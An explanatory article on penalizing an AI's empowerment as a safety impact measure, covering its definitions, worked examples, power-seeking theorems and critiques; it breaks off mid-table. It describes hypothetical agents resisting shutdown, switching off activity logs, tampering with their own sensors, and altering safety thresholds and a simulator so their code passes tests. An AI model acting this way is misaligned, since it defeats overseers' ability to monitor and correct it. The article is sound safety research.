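# Empowerment as an impact measure: penalizing an AI's potential influence

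## What empowerment measures and how it is calculated

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's choice of actions can determine what happens to it next. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *Empowerment* (2005) as something for an agent to seek, and most researchers have used it that way since. AI safety researchers have also considered penalizing an AI for its empowerment, so that it would have an incentive to avoid positions from which it could easily do damage.

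### Agents, rewards and penalties for impact

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent takes an *action*, and the world moves from its current *state* to a new one, often partly by chance. The agent chooses its actions using a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. After each action, the agent receives a numerical score, called the *reward*, and learning means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

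A reward for one task covers only that task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts an agent that must get from one point to another quickly, with a vase on the shortest path, and an agent that must break eggs to make an omelette. Both agents will break something permanently, but only the broken vase is a *side effect*, a change to the world that the task did not require. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but rooms also contain electrical sockets and painted walls, and nobody can list everything in advance.

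An *impact measure* replaces the list with one general quantity, which the designer subtracts from the reward:

total reward = r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures the impact, and β sets how heavily impact counts. The measure d compares the present state with a *baseline* s′, such as the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing. With a sensible β, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through it, while the large reward for the omelette easily outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs. An *empowerment penalty* uses the agent's own empowerment as d, as Amodei, Olah and colleagues suggested in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).

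### A utility function that needs no task

Engineers who build adaptive systems usually write a utility function, which scores how good each situation is, and they have to write a new one for each system and task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a single function that would fit any system and task.

Klyubin and colleagues took the idea for empowerment from things that living things already pursue. In the board game Othello, players improved markedly once they discovered that, other things being equal, it is better to have more moves available, a quantity called *mobility*. Money widens what a person can do, and high rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates. Sugar around a bacterium lets it survive longer and so reach more places. Klyubin and colleagues conjectured that living things benefit from a general sense of how many options they have, because evolution, which corrects mistakes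 largely through death, gives too little feedback to tune behaviour for every situation. The measure does not depend on this biological hypothesis.

Empowerment measures how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. Counting the available actions doesn't measure this, because a hundred actions that all lead to the same result give the agent no control, and a single action may lead to different results on different occasions. Claude Shannon's theory of communication provides a way to measure it. If we treat the agent's actions as the message sent and the later situation as the message received, the agent's control is the amount of information that gets through.

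### From mutual information to empowerment

*Mutual information* is the number of bits that one variable tells us, on average, about another. For a message X and a received signal Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ]

summed over all values of x and y. The term p(y|x) is the probability of receiving y when the sender sends x, and p(y) is the probability of receiving y overall. If y is equally likely whatever the sender does, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and no information gets through. The same quantity equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits: our uncertainty about the signal, less whatever uncertainty remains once we know the message.

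Mutual information depends on how often the sender uses each message. *Channel capacity* removes that dependence by taking the best case:

C = max I(X; Y), over all distributions p(x)

Empowerment applies this to an agent. Let Aⁿ be the agent's next n actions and Sₜ₊ₙ what it senses n steps from now. Then

n-step empowerment = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), over all distributions p(aⁿ) of action sequences

The number n is the *horizon*. In the 2005 version, the agent commits to the whole sequence of actions in advance, without observing the world between actions. In several recent papers, later actions can depend on what has happened so far, which is closer to how a trained agent behaves.

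Because the formula takes a maximum over the ways an agent could choose its actions, empowerment counts abilities that the agent rarely or never uses. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state while the last leads to another. An agent that chooses among them evenly transmits only about 0.08 bits, because it rarely takes the last action. Its empowerment is one bit, the amount it would transmit if it took the last action half the time. The mutual information between the actions an agent actually takes and later states, without the maximization, is called *effective empowerment*. In this example, it is zero for an agent that never takes the last action.

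*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiker to illustrate the difference between empowerment and effective empowerment. A hiker standing on a summit has empowerment because many trails lead down from it, while effective empowerment involves actually walking down one trail or another by choice.

### Worked examples on a grid

In their survey *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive that when every action sequence has exactly one outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. For example, an agent on a grid of square cells might sense its own position and have five actions: stay put, or move one cell north, south, east or west. Moving into a wall leaves it where it was.

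| Situation | Action sequences | Cells it can end in | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed one-cell room, 1 step | 5 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Corner, 1 step | 5 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Open cell, 1 step | 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Open cell, 2 steps | 25 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Open cell, 5 steps | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 bits |

The agent in the sealed room has the same five actions as any other agent, but its empowerment is zero because they all leave it in the same place. In the open, the 25 possible two-step sequences lead to only 13 cells, because many of them end in the same place (north then east ends where east then north does). An agent in the open can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. Its empowerment is the logarithm of that count, so doubling a long horizon adds only about two bits.

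Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons to light one of two lamps, and the wrong lamp comes on 10% of the time. If the agent uses both buttons equally, each lamp lights half the time, so our uncertainty about which lamp will light is one bit. Knowing which button the agent pressed reduces that uncertainty to −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or 0.47 bits. The choice of button therefore carries 0.53 bits of information about the lamp. At an error rate of 50%, it would carry none, even though the agent would still have two buttons.

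### Sensors or the state of the world

In the 2005 definition by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, the receiving end of the channel is the agent's own sensors, so an effect counts only if the agent can perceive it. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will but never perceives any result, directly or indirectly, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon notices it.

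*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), a second paper by the same three authors that year, showed how much this can matter. The agent could push a box on the open grid in two versions of the experiment, which differed only in whether it sensed the box. When the agent sensed only its own position, its five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without the box. When it also sensed the box, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent could now tell apart paths that ended in the same cell but left the box in different places.

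AI safety writing usually measures influence over the state of the world rather than over the agent's sensor readings. Amodei and colleagues define empowerment by the agent's potential future state, and the recent work of Ji, Levine and their co-authors also measures influence on states. This seems better for a safety penalty, because a sensor-based penalty would not penalize an AI for the power to cause damage it cannot perceive. However, someone still has to decide what the description of the state should include, since a full description contains a great deal that nobody cares about. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) handles this by redefining a "sensor" as whatever picks out the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. This brings the sensor-based and state-based definitions together, and the measure then depends on which parts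 are selected.

### Calculating it, and where calculation breaks down

Counting cells works only without noise. For noisy worlds the standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It needs to know, for each action sequence, the probability of every outcome, and then it proceeds in rounds:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
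2. Score each sequence by how far its outcomes differ from the average outcomes over all sequences at their current probabilities.
3. Multiply each probability by the exponential of its score, and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to one.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate of the capacity stops changing.

Sequences with distinctive results gain weight and redundant ones lose it, until the distribution settles on the one that carries the most information.

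Empowerment is hard to compute because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. Five actions give 5ⁿ sequences of n steps, which is 3,125 for five steps, about 9.8 million for ten, and about 95 trillion for twenty. In the version that Jung and colleagues use, the work in each round grows with the square of that number. This calculation gives the empowerment of a single state, but an agent that steers by empowerment needs the figure for each state it might enter next. The number of possible states also grows quickly. Ten movable objects with a hundred possible positions each can be arranged in 10²⁰ ways.

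Without noise, an agent's empowerment over continuous quantities such as angles and speeds would be infinite, because an exact real number can hold unlimited digits and so carry unlimited information. Researchers therefore have to assume some noise, and the result depends on how much they assume. Every action looks distinct if the assumed noise is too low, and none does if it is too high. Jung and colleagues write that they set the noise level and the horizon by trial and error.

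Even when empowerment can be computed over a very long horizon, it can fail to distinguish between positions. Salge and colleagues consider a maze of 100 cells and a horizon of 100 steps. The agent can reach every cell from any other within that horizon, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, wherever it stands.

For large problems, researchers therefore estimate empowerment. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents the most capable method so far, which trains an agent in a set of skills and measures how well an observer could tell which skill it was using from where it ends up. The result is a lower bound, since better skills might have shown more control. This is good enough for finding promising states but less suitable as a basis for a penalty, because the agent may have more power than it is penalized for. Other researchers have begun to estimate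 empowerment for language-model agents.

### What agents do when they maximize it

Nearly all of this work treats empowerment as an *intrinsic reward*, a reward that comes from the agent's own situation instead of from a task. Some designers use it alone, and others add it to an ordinary reward. In *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019) found that adding it improved the early performance of simulated robots. Their objective has the same form as the impact penalty above, except that it adds empowerment instead of subtracting it.

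Jung and colleagues gave three simulated machines no goal except to move toward higher empowerment. A pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly swung back and forth until it stood upright, then stayed there. A bicycle stayed upright from a wide range of starting positions. An acrobot, a two-part arm that hangs from a bar, swung itself upright above the bar and balanced there. Engineers normally write these goals in by hand. The reason they emerge is clearest for the bicycle, which has zero empowerment once it has fallen because no action then makes any difference.

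In mazes, agents that maximize empowerment head for the central cells, from which they can reach the most places. Ji and colleagues have proved more generally that highly empowered states lie at the centre of the region of possible futures. But an agent that only maximizes empowerment will not go to the state its designer wants if that state offers few options.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* reports the richest behaviour, from tests in Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft. Ji and colleagues measured only the agent's control over its inventory, because with a wider measure it could have scored by manipulating its own hunger or health. With no reward from the game, the agent reached 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements in a typical run, against about 5.5 for the best earlier method of reward-free exploration. It gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools.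 It dodged or killed zombies and skeletons, because it would lose all control if it died, and early in training it learned to build a shelter against them. Ji and colleagues describe this pattern as accruing power and then spending it. Another agent, rewarded only for staying alive, learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

In a simple example from Amodei and colleagues, an agent locked in a small room has low empowerment. Having a key increases its empowerment because it can then get outside and affect things there within a few steps, so an agent that maximizes empowerment would pick up the key.

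## The case for penalizing an AI's own empowerment

Amodei and colleagues proposed the penalty as one of five approaches to side effects, under the heading "Penalize Influence". They wanted an agent to avoid both causing side effects and getting into positions where it could easily cause them. For example, they would prefer that an office-cleaning robot not take a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if doing so were convenient and the robot did not intend to use the water there.

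### Why unused abilities matter

An impact measure that compares outcomes with and without the robot would not stop it from bringing in the bucket. If the robot crosses the room without spilling any water, the electronics end up just as they would have been without it, so the penalty is close to zero. The danger is what might go wrong while the bucket is there. The robot might trip, its model of the room might be wrong, or its designers might have given it a reward it could increase by pouring the water out.

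An empowerment penalty applies as soon as the robot carries the bucket in. The robot can now wet one machine or another, and each new outcome it can bring about adds to its empowerment. Because the formula takes a maximum over all ways of acting, the robot can't lower its empowerment by planning to be careful.

Penalizing empowerment also doesn't require anyone to list what is valuable in the room. Amodei and colleagues argue that side effects are similar across very different tasks, so a general solution might carry over between them. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. They also expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged the world partly to suit themselves and side effects disturb that arrangement. An agent with more influence can disturb more of it by mistake.

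Amodei and colleagues proposed the penalty as a starting point for research and warned that the plain version would not quite work, because empowerment measures precision of control more than total impact. Robert Miles, a science communicator focused on AI safety, explained their paper in a series of videos for viewers with little or no technical background. He also discussed why it is so hard to specify what we want, which is the difficulty behind side effects, in *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast.

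### What the penalty costs an agent

Writing Eₙ(s) for the agent's n-step empowerment in state s, the reward at each step becomes

r(s, a) − β · Eₙ(s)

The coefficient β is the penalty for each bit of empowerment the agent has at each step. Suppose an agent in a locked room can reach 4 cells within its horizon, and a key would raise that to 16. Without noise, the key raises its empowerment from log₂ 4 = 2 bits to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Holding the key for ten steps therefore adds 2 × 10 × β = 20β to the penalty. If the agent needs the key for a task worth 5 points, taking it raises the agent's total score only when β is below 0.25.

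The table below compares the agent's choices at β = 0.2. The master key opens enough doors for the agent to reach 1,024 cells.

| Choice | Empowerment | Extra penalty over ten steps | Net gain from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the key, skip the task | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Take the key and keep it | 4 bits | 4 | 1 |
| Take the key, return it after two steps | 4 bits, then 2 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Take the master key and keep it | 10 bits | 16 | −11 |

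The proposal is attractive because the agent takes the smallest key that will do the job and gives it back as soon as it can. It has to put the key somewhere it couldn't reach again within n steps, or its empowerment stays high. Computer security engineers follow a similar rule when they give each program only the permissions it needs. But if β is below 0.0625, even the master key is worth taking for this task, and a very high β would stop the agent from doing anything useful.

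A designer could instead penalize only a rise in empowerment above a baseline state s′:

r(s, a) − β · max(0, Eₙ(s) − Eₙ(s′))

If the baseline is the locked room without the key, the penalty for taking the key is still 20β. The two versions differ when empowerment falls. Suppose the agent could shut itself in a one-cell closet, where its empowerment is zero. Under the plain penalty at β = 0.2, doing so reduces its penalty by 4 points over ten steps, so it would choose the closet over a task worth 3 points that it could do in the room. Under the baseline version, it gains nothing by entering the closet, so it does the task.

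However, the baseline version depends on choosing a good baseline. If s′ is the starting state and somebody else unlocks the door, the agent's empowerment rises, and the penalty gives it a reason to lock the door again. The baseline can instead be the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. This avoids the problem, because the door would have been unlocked anyway. But "doing nothing" can be hard to define. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive.

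### The link to power-seeking

The bucket example is about accidents. A more ambitious argument for the penalty starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A robot can't fetch coffee or make paperclips if someone has switched it off, so staying switched on helps with both. Money, information and access to computers also help with many goals. If most goals give an agent a reason to gain options, a penalty on options works against that incentive, and the designer doesn't need to know which goal the agent has ended up with.

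Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the informal idea into theorems. They treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by averaging over goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · average over R of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, representing one possible goal. V*(s) is the most reward under R that an agent starting in state s could expect to collect. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

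Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can move freely between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With k such states, POWER is k/(k + 1), so it would be 0.80 for an agent free to settle in any of 4 cells and 0.94 for one free to settle in any of 16. The key raises both POWER and empowerment, although the two measures diverge in some other environments.

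### What the theorems prove

The core of the proof is swapping the rewards of two states. Suppose an agent can go left to a single final state, A, or right to a choice between two, B and C. For every assignment of rewards that makes A the best state, exchanging the rewards of A and B gives another that makes B the best. Going left therefore can't be optimal in more than half of the assignments. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, going right is optimal in four of the six possible assignments.

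Turner and colleagues generalize this argument. They prove that if one state's options include a relabelled copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward functions. "Most" here means that, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards among the states favour the claim as oppose it. Under some further conditions, actions that keep more options open also tend to be optimal, whatever the discount rate.

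These results require exact symmetries that few environments have. Another theorem applies more widely, to agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. Such agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run possibilities, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so these agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid immediate death, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

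The theorems cover optimal agents in fully observable worlds with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalize, but they note that real tasks are often only partly observable and that trained agents are rarely optimal. They also write that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

Even within the model, optimal agents do not always seek POWER. In one counterexample, going north keeps three final states available and going northeast keeps only two of them, so north has the higher POWER (3/4 against 2/3). But northeast reaches those two states more directly, so north is optimal only when the third state is the best, which happens a third of the time.

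Shutdown is the most encouraging case for an empowerment penalty. An agent that has been shut down has no empowerment, so under the plain penalty, an agent that resists shutdown incurs a penalty of β · Eₙ(s) for every extra step it keeps running. This directly opposes the tendency described by the theorems. Whether the penalty is enough depends on the task, because the theorems don't show how strong that tendency is. If staying on is worth a million points to the agent, a penalty on a few bits of empowerment at a modest β won't change its decision. With a β large enough to change that decision, an agent with an ordinary task may switch itself off instead of working.

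### Why no single scale captures power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the convergence claim without relying on Turner and colleagues' reward structure. He models an agent that maximizes expected utility in a tree of choices and chance events, which ends in one of finitely many outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

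To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random. He assumes that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no range of utility functions is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. He then compares two positions, A and B, using four definitions of "wider":

| A gives more power than B if A's lotteries | How often a random agent chooses A |
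|---|---|
| include all of B's and some others | More often than B |
| extend beyond B's in every direction | Always, with probability 1 |
| include all of B's and some others, after relabelling outcomes | At least as often as B |
| extend beyond B's in every direction, after relabelling outcomes | More often than B |

Survival, free information and all-purpose resources such as money fit these definitions, with some idealization. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then it's possible that none of the definitions applies. Tarsney proves that this can't be fixed, because no ranking of every pair of positions can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

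His proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose depends on which kind of goal is more common.

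Empowerment is a single number, so it does rank these positions. Choosing which outcome to rule out gives about 0.152 bits of empowerment, and choosing which outcome to raise gives about 0.133 bits. An empowerment penalty would therefore be slightly higher for the first position, even for an agent that strongly prefers the second. The penalty can still discourage large gains in control, but it can't match every agent's incentive to seek power.

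Tarsney's positive results are most useful for an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, since that position is attractive for nearly every goal. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and has other downsides, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what an AI will do. The power-seeking argument for a penalty is therefore stronger for AIs that could plausibly gain overwhelming control.

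### From seeking power to catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the inference from these results to human disempowerment. He argues that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, the agent may not pursue it, let alone pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

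He makes three objections to the argument that Turner and colleagues build on their theorems. One is that avoiding shutdown is different from seeking to disempower people. An agent could want to stay on to save whales, for example. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Another objection is that the problem may have an easy fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If we reply that a sophisticated agent would see all of Dreamland as more or less one state, we give up the state-counting that the theorems' conclusion about shutdown depends on. Dreamland is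 also awkward for an empowerment penalty, because 1,024 such states, each one step from every other, would give the agent 10 bits of empowerment and no ability to harm anyone.

Thorstad's deepest objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Most ways of reassigning those numbers among the four acts would favour a crime, but that doesn't make him likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI with reasonably good training may be very unlikely to end up with the rearranged values. As evidence that language models understand such values, he reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, but this is weak evidence about how an agent would act when harmful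 behaviour raised its reward.

Thorstad's argument shows that the theorems shouldn't be read as a forecast. It weakens the case for a penalty less, because a penalty is a precaution against training that has gone wrong. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. The bucket of water example also gives a reason to limit an agent's influence even if the agent never seeks power.

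### Limiting an agent that has the wrong goal

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also argues mathematically that limiting a capable agent can make it more useful. The paper studies an agent whose reward only approximates what its designer wants. In one example, a coding agent maintains software for an energy grid and earns more reward when there are fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A very capable agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An incompetent agent would have left the grid much as it was.

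Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a reward that stays safe under full optimization must contain an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences. One condition is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. They relax this condition in a second theorem, which allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value.

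They then consider an agent that optimizes less. It chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximize

λ · (expected approximate reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

The distribution P₀ covers the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. The KL divergence measures how far P has moved from P₀. When λ is zero, the agent stays at P₀ and does no optimization. As λ grows, it comes closer to fully optimizing the approximate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that there is some approximate reward and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than P₀ by the designer's true standard, however few bits the designer can communicate. The only condition is some chance that the policies in P₀ differ in how well they do. They call this result "Goldilocks' Law". It doesn't provide a way to find a suitable λ.

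Developers already use similar constraints when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues add that these constraints also limit how much value the AI can produce.

The formula in Goldilocks' Law resembles an empowerment penalty, since both subtract a cost from a reward, but it constrains the agent to stay close to a base distribution of policies rather than to have low empowerment. A coding agent with full access to the grid can satisfy this constraint by behaving like the base policies, and its empowerment remains very high because of what it could do with that access. In a sealed one-cell room, where every action leaves the agent in the same place, its empowerment is zero even if its behaviour strays far from the base policies. An empowerment penalty gives the coding agent a reason to give up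 its access to the grid, while the constraint in Goldilocks' Law only limits how the agent uses it.

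## Objections to the penalty and the evidence on them

An empowerment penalty gives an agent a reason to give up dangerous access, but the strength of that reason depends on how many bits of empowerment the access adds. That number can be much smaller for a catastrophic ability than for a harmless one.

### Bits do not measure stakes

Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent with a button that cuts the electricity to a million homes. Because the agent can only press it or not, the button adds at most one bit to its empowerment, the same as the switch on a desk lamp. At β = 0.2, the penalty for having the button is at most 0.2 points per step. With a separate switch for each home, the agent would have a million bits of empowerment, even though the worst it could do would be the same.

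Their opposite example is an agent whose actions somebody writes down in a notebook. If the agent takes ten actions and chooses each from eight options, it can produce 8¹⁰, or 2³⁰, different written sequences. The notebook therefore gives it 30 bits of empowerment and a penalty of 6 points per step, although nobody is in any danger. For a software agent, the notebook would be an activity log. The penalty would give the agent a reason to switch off the log, which developers need to notice misbehaviour.

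Amodei and colleagues leave the search for variants that capture influence more precisely to future research. A designer could reduce the notebook's 30 bits to zero by leaving it out of the description of the state. That doesn't help with the button, because "power on" and "power off" are still only two outcomes. To penalize the button more than the lamp, the designer would have to weight outcomes by how much they matter, but the penalty's main attraction was that nobody had to list what matters.

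Replacing empowerment with POWER, which averages an agent's success over many possible goals, doesn't solve this either. If every state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1, an agent that can settle on either position of the button has a POWER of 2/3, and one that can settle on any of the 2³⁰ notebook pages has a POWER of almost 1. The ranking improves only if the goals in the average reflect what people care about.

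### Lowering the score by doing harm

The plain penalty can also reward destruction. If an agent near an intact vase can break it or leave it alone without giving up any other option, the vase doubles the number of outcomes the agent can bring about, which adds one bit of empowerment at every step. Breaking the vase removes that bit for good. Over twenty steps, this lowers the agent's total penalty by 20β, or 4 points at β = 0.2. Amodei and colleagues describe this as destroying a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

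Penalizing empowerment only when it rises above a baseline reduces the incentive to break vases but doesn't remove it. An agent at or below the baseline gains nothing by breaking one. But if picking up a key has put the agent 2 bits above the baseline, it could cancel the penalty by breaking two vases, which would bring it back down to the baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues use a *stepwise* baseline, which would stop this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent would receive a penalty of 2β when it takes the key and couldn't offset it later by breaking things. But the penalty for keeping the key for a thousand steps would then be no larger than for keeping it for one, so the agent would lose its reason to return it.

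An agent could also tamper with itself. Under the sensor-based definition, a robot that covers its own camera reduces its empowerment without becoming any less dangerous. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar problem with badly designed rewards, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for an absence of mess disables its vision so that it won't find any. Measuring influence on the state of the world instead removes most of this incentive, but some remains if the definition lets later actions depend on what the agent has observed, because a blind robot can't correct its course.

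Clumsiness also lowers the penalty, because noise lowers empowerment. A robot with a loose grip controls a bucket of water less precisely, so its penalty is smaller, even though it is more likely to spill the water on the electronics.

An experiment that rewarded empowerment instead of penalizing it supports this worry. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020), a simulated agent could take a short, dangerous route or a longer, safer one. Empowerment was lower inside a tunnel, where the agent's controls worked less well. Adding empowerment to the reward, as a measure of the agent's own safety, changed which route it preferred. Subtracting empowerment would push the agent toward places where it has poor control.

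A designer could prevent both kinds of tampering by always calculating empowerment as if the robot were in full working order. But a robot that has shut down would then also count as fully working, so the penalty would no longer give it an incentive to accept shutdown.

### Penalizing losses instead of gains

Krakovna and colleagues make another objection that people could easily mistake for an objection to the 2016 proposal. They consider a penalty on *reductions* in empowerment, which encourages an agent to preserve its options. If s is the present state and s′ is again the baseline state (not the state after the action), the agent pays only when its empowerment is below the baseline:

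r(s, a) − β · max(0, Eₙ(s′) − Eₙ(s))

One example is a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi. Suppose the agent destroys the sushi and puts a vase in its place. It can no longer reach states that contain the sushi, but it can now reach states that contain the vase. If it could reach four states before and can reach four different ones now, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits both times, so the penalty is zero. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) repeats the objection. Relative reachability, which compares the two situations state by state, was partly a response to this problem.

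The table below shows how much each action adds to the penalty per step, compared with doing nothing, under four versions of the penalty. The agent starts with 4 bits of empowerment. In the last row, doing nothing would lead to shutdown, so the baseline is zero bits.

| Action | Plain penalty | Penalty on rises | Penalty on reductions | Penalty on any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a key (+2 bits) | 2β | 2β | 0 | 2β |
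| Break a vase (−1 bit) | −β | 0 | β | β |
| Replace sushi with a vase (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch itself off (−4 bits) | −4β | 0 | 4β | 4β |
| Block its own shutdown (+4 bits) | 4β | 4β | 0 | 4β |

The penalty on reductions protects the vase but does not stop the agent from taking keys or blocking its own shutdown. Turner (2022) raises the shutdown problem for impact measures that penalize only losses in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that an agent should accept shutdown without having a reason to shut itself down. Penalizing any change meets both conditions in the table but misses the swap, because all four versions measure the agent's options as a single total.

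Krakovna and colleagues also point out that an agent that maximizes empowerment would tend to interfere with other people. It might take the sushi off the belt before a customer can eat it, because eating it removes options. An agent under the plain penalty has the opposite incentive and benefits when the sushi disappears, whether the customer eats it or the agent throws it away.

### The same number of bits can hide different amounts of control

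Turner and colleagues give two examples in which empowerment is a poor guide to an agent's control over its future. In one, a state's empowerment depends on whether the horizon n is odd or even, so it never settles on a value as n grows. Suppose, for example, that a robot has to alternate between a central hub and any of four rooms. Its empowerment at the hub is 2 bits when n is odd, because it can end up in any of the four rooms, and zero when n is even, because it always ends up back at the hub.

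The other example compares two environments, which we can picture as layouts of two corridors and two rooms. The agent passes through a corridor and then stays in a room. In the *fixed* layout, each corridor leads to its own room, while in the *open* layout, both corridors lead to both rooms. In either layout, the agent can be in either corridor after one step and in either room after two or more, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon.

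However, the agent has more control in the open layout. Suppose it earns one point for passing through the left corridor and another for ending in the right room. It can earn both in the open layout, but in the fixed layout the left corridor leads to the left room, so it has to choose between them.

Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment could count trajectories, the sequences of states an agent passes through, instead of only final states. The fixed layout has two trajectories, for an empowerment of 1 bit, and the open layout has four, for 2 bits. They still prefer POWER for this kind of problem because it is based on how well the agent can achieve goals.

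The example is a weaker objection to a penalty than to the measure itself, because the penalty applies at every step. In the fixed layout, the agent incurs a penalty of β at the start and none in the corridor, where it has no choice left. In the open layout, it incurs β in both places, so the totals for the two layouts match the trajectory count.

Counting trajectories would also make the notebook problem worse, because the agent's path is itself a record of its actions. Over five steps on the open grid, an agent has 5.93 bits of ordinary empowerment. But its 3,125 action sequences all trace different paths, so the trajectory version would give it 11.61 bits for movement alone. Turner and colleagues would count only policies that always take the same action in the same state, which rules out some of those paths but leaves many.

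In his thesis, Turner objects more broadly that the 2016 proposal depends on an arbitrary choice of horizon, and that a small change to the horizon can make empowerment jump. An agent with a five-step horizon could leave a dangerous key six steps away. Its empowerment would fall as if the key were gone, although it could walk back and pick it up. A longer horizon would close this loophole, but a very long one would hide the differences between positions, as in the 100-cell maze. A designer could make the drop gradual by averaging empowerment over several horizons, with more weight on shorter ones.

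### Experiments with related penalties

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent under an empowerment penalty, so nobody knows how often these problems would arise. The closest evidence comes from experiments that penalize other measures of power.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several agents on ten text-based games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. People had labelled the choices in these games for power-seeking, ethical violations and harm to other characters. Power here means physical energy, money, social influence and influence over others' well-being. One agent trained only to score points. Another trained with an "artificial conscience", a language model that predicts which actions are harmful and makes them less attractive to the agent. A third method adjusted an agent's choices after training.

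| Agent | Power (random play = 100) | Game points |
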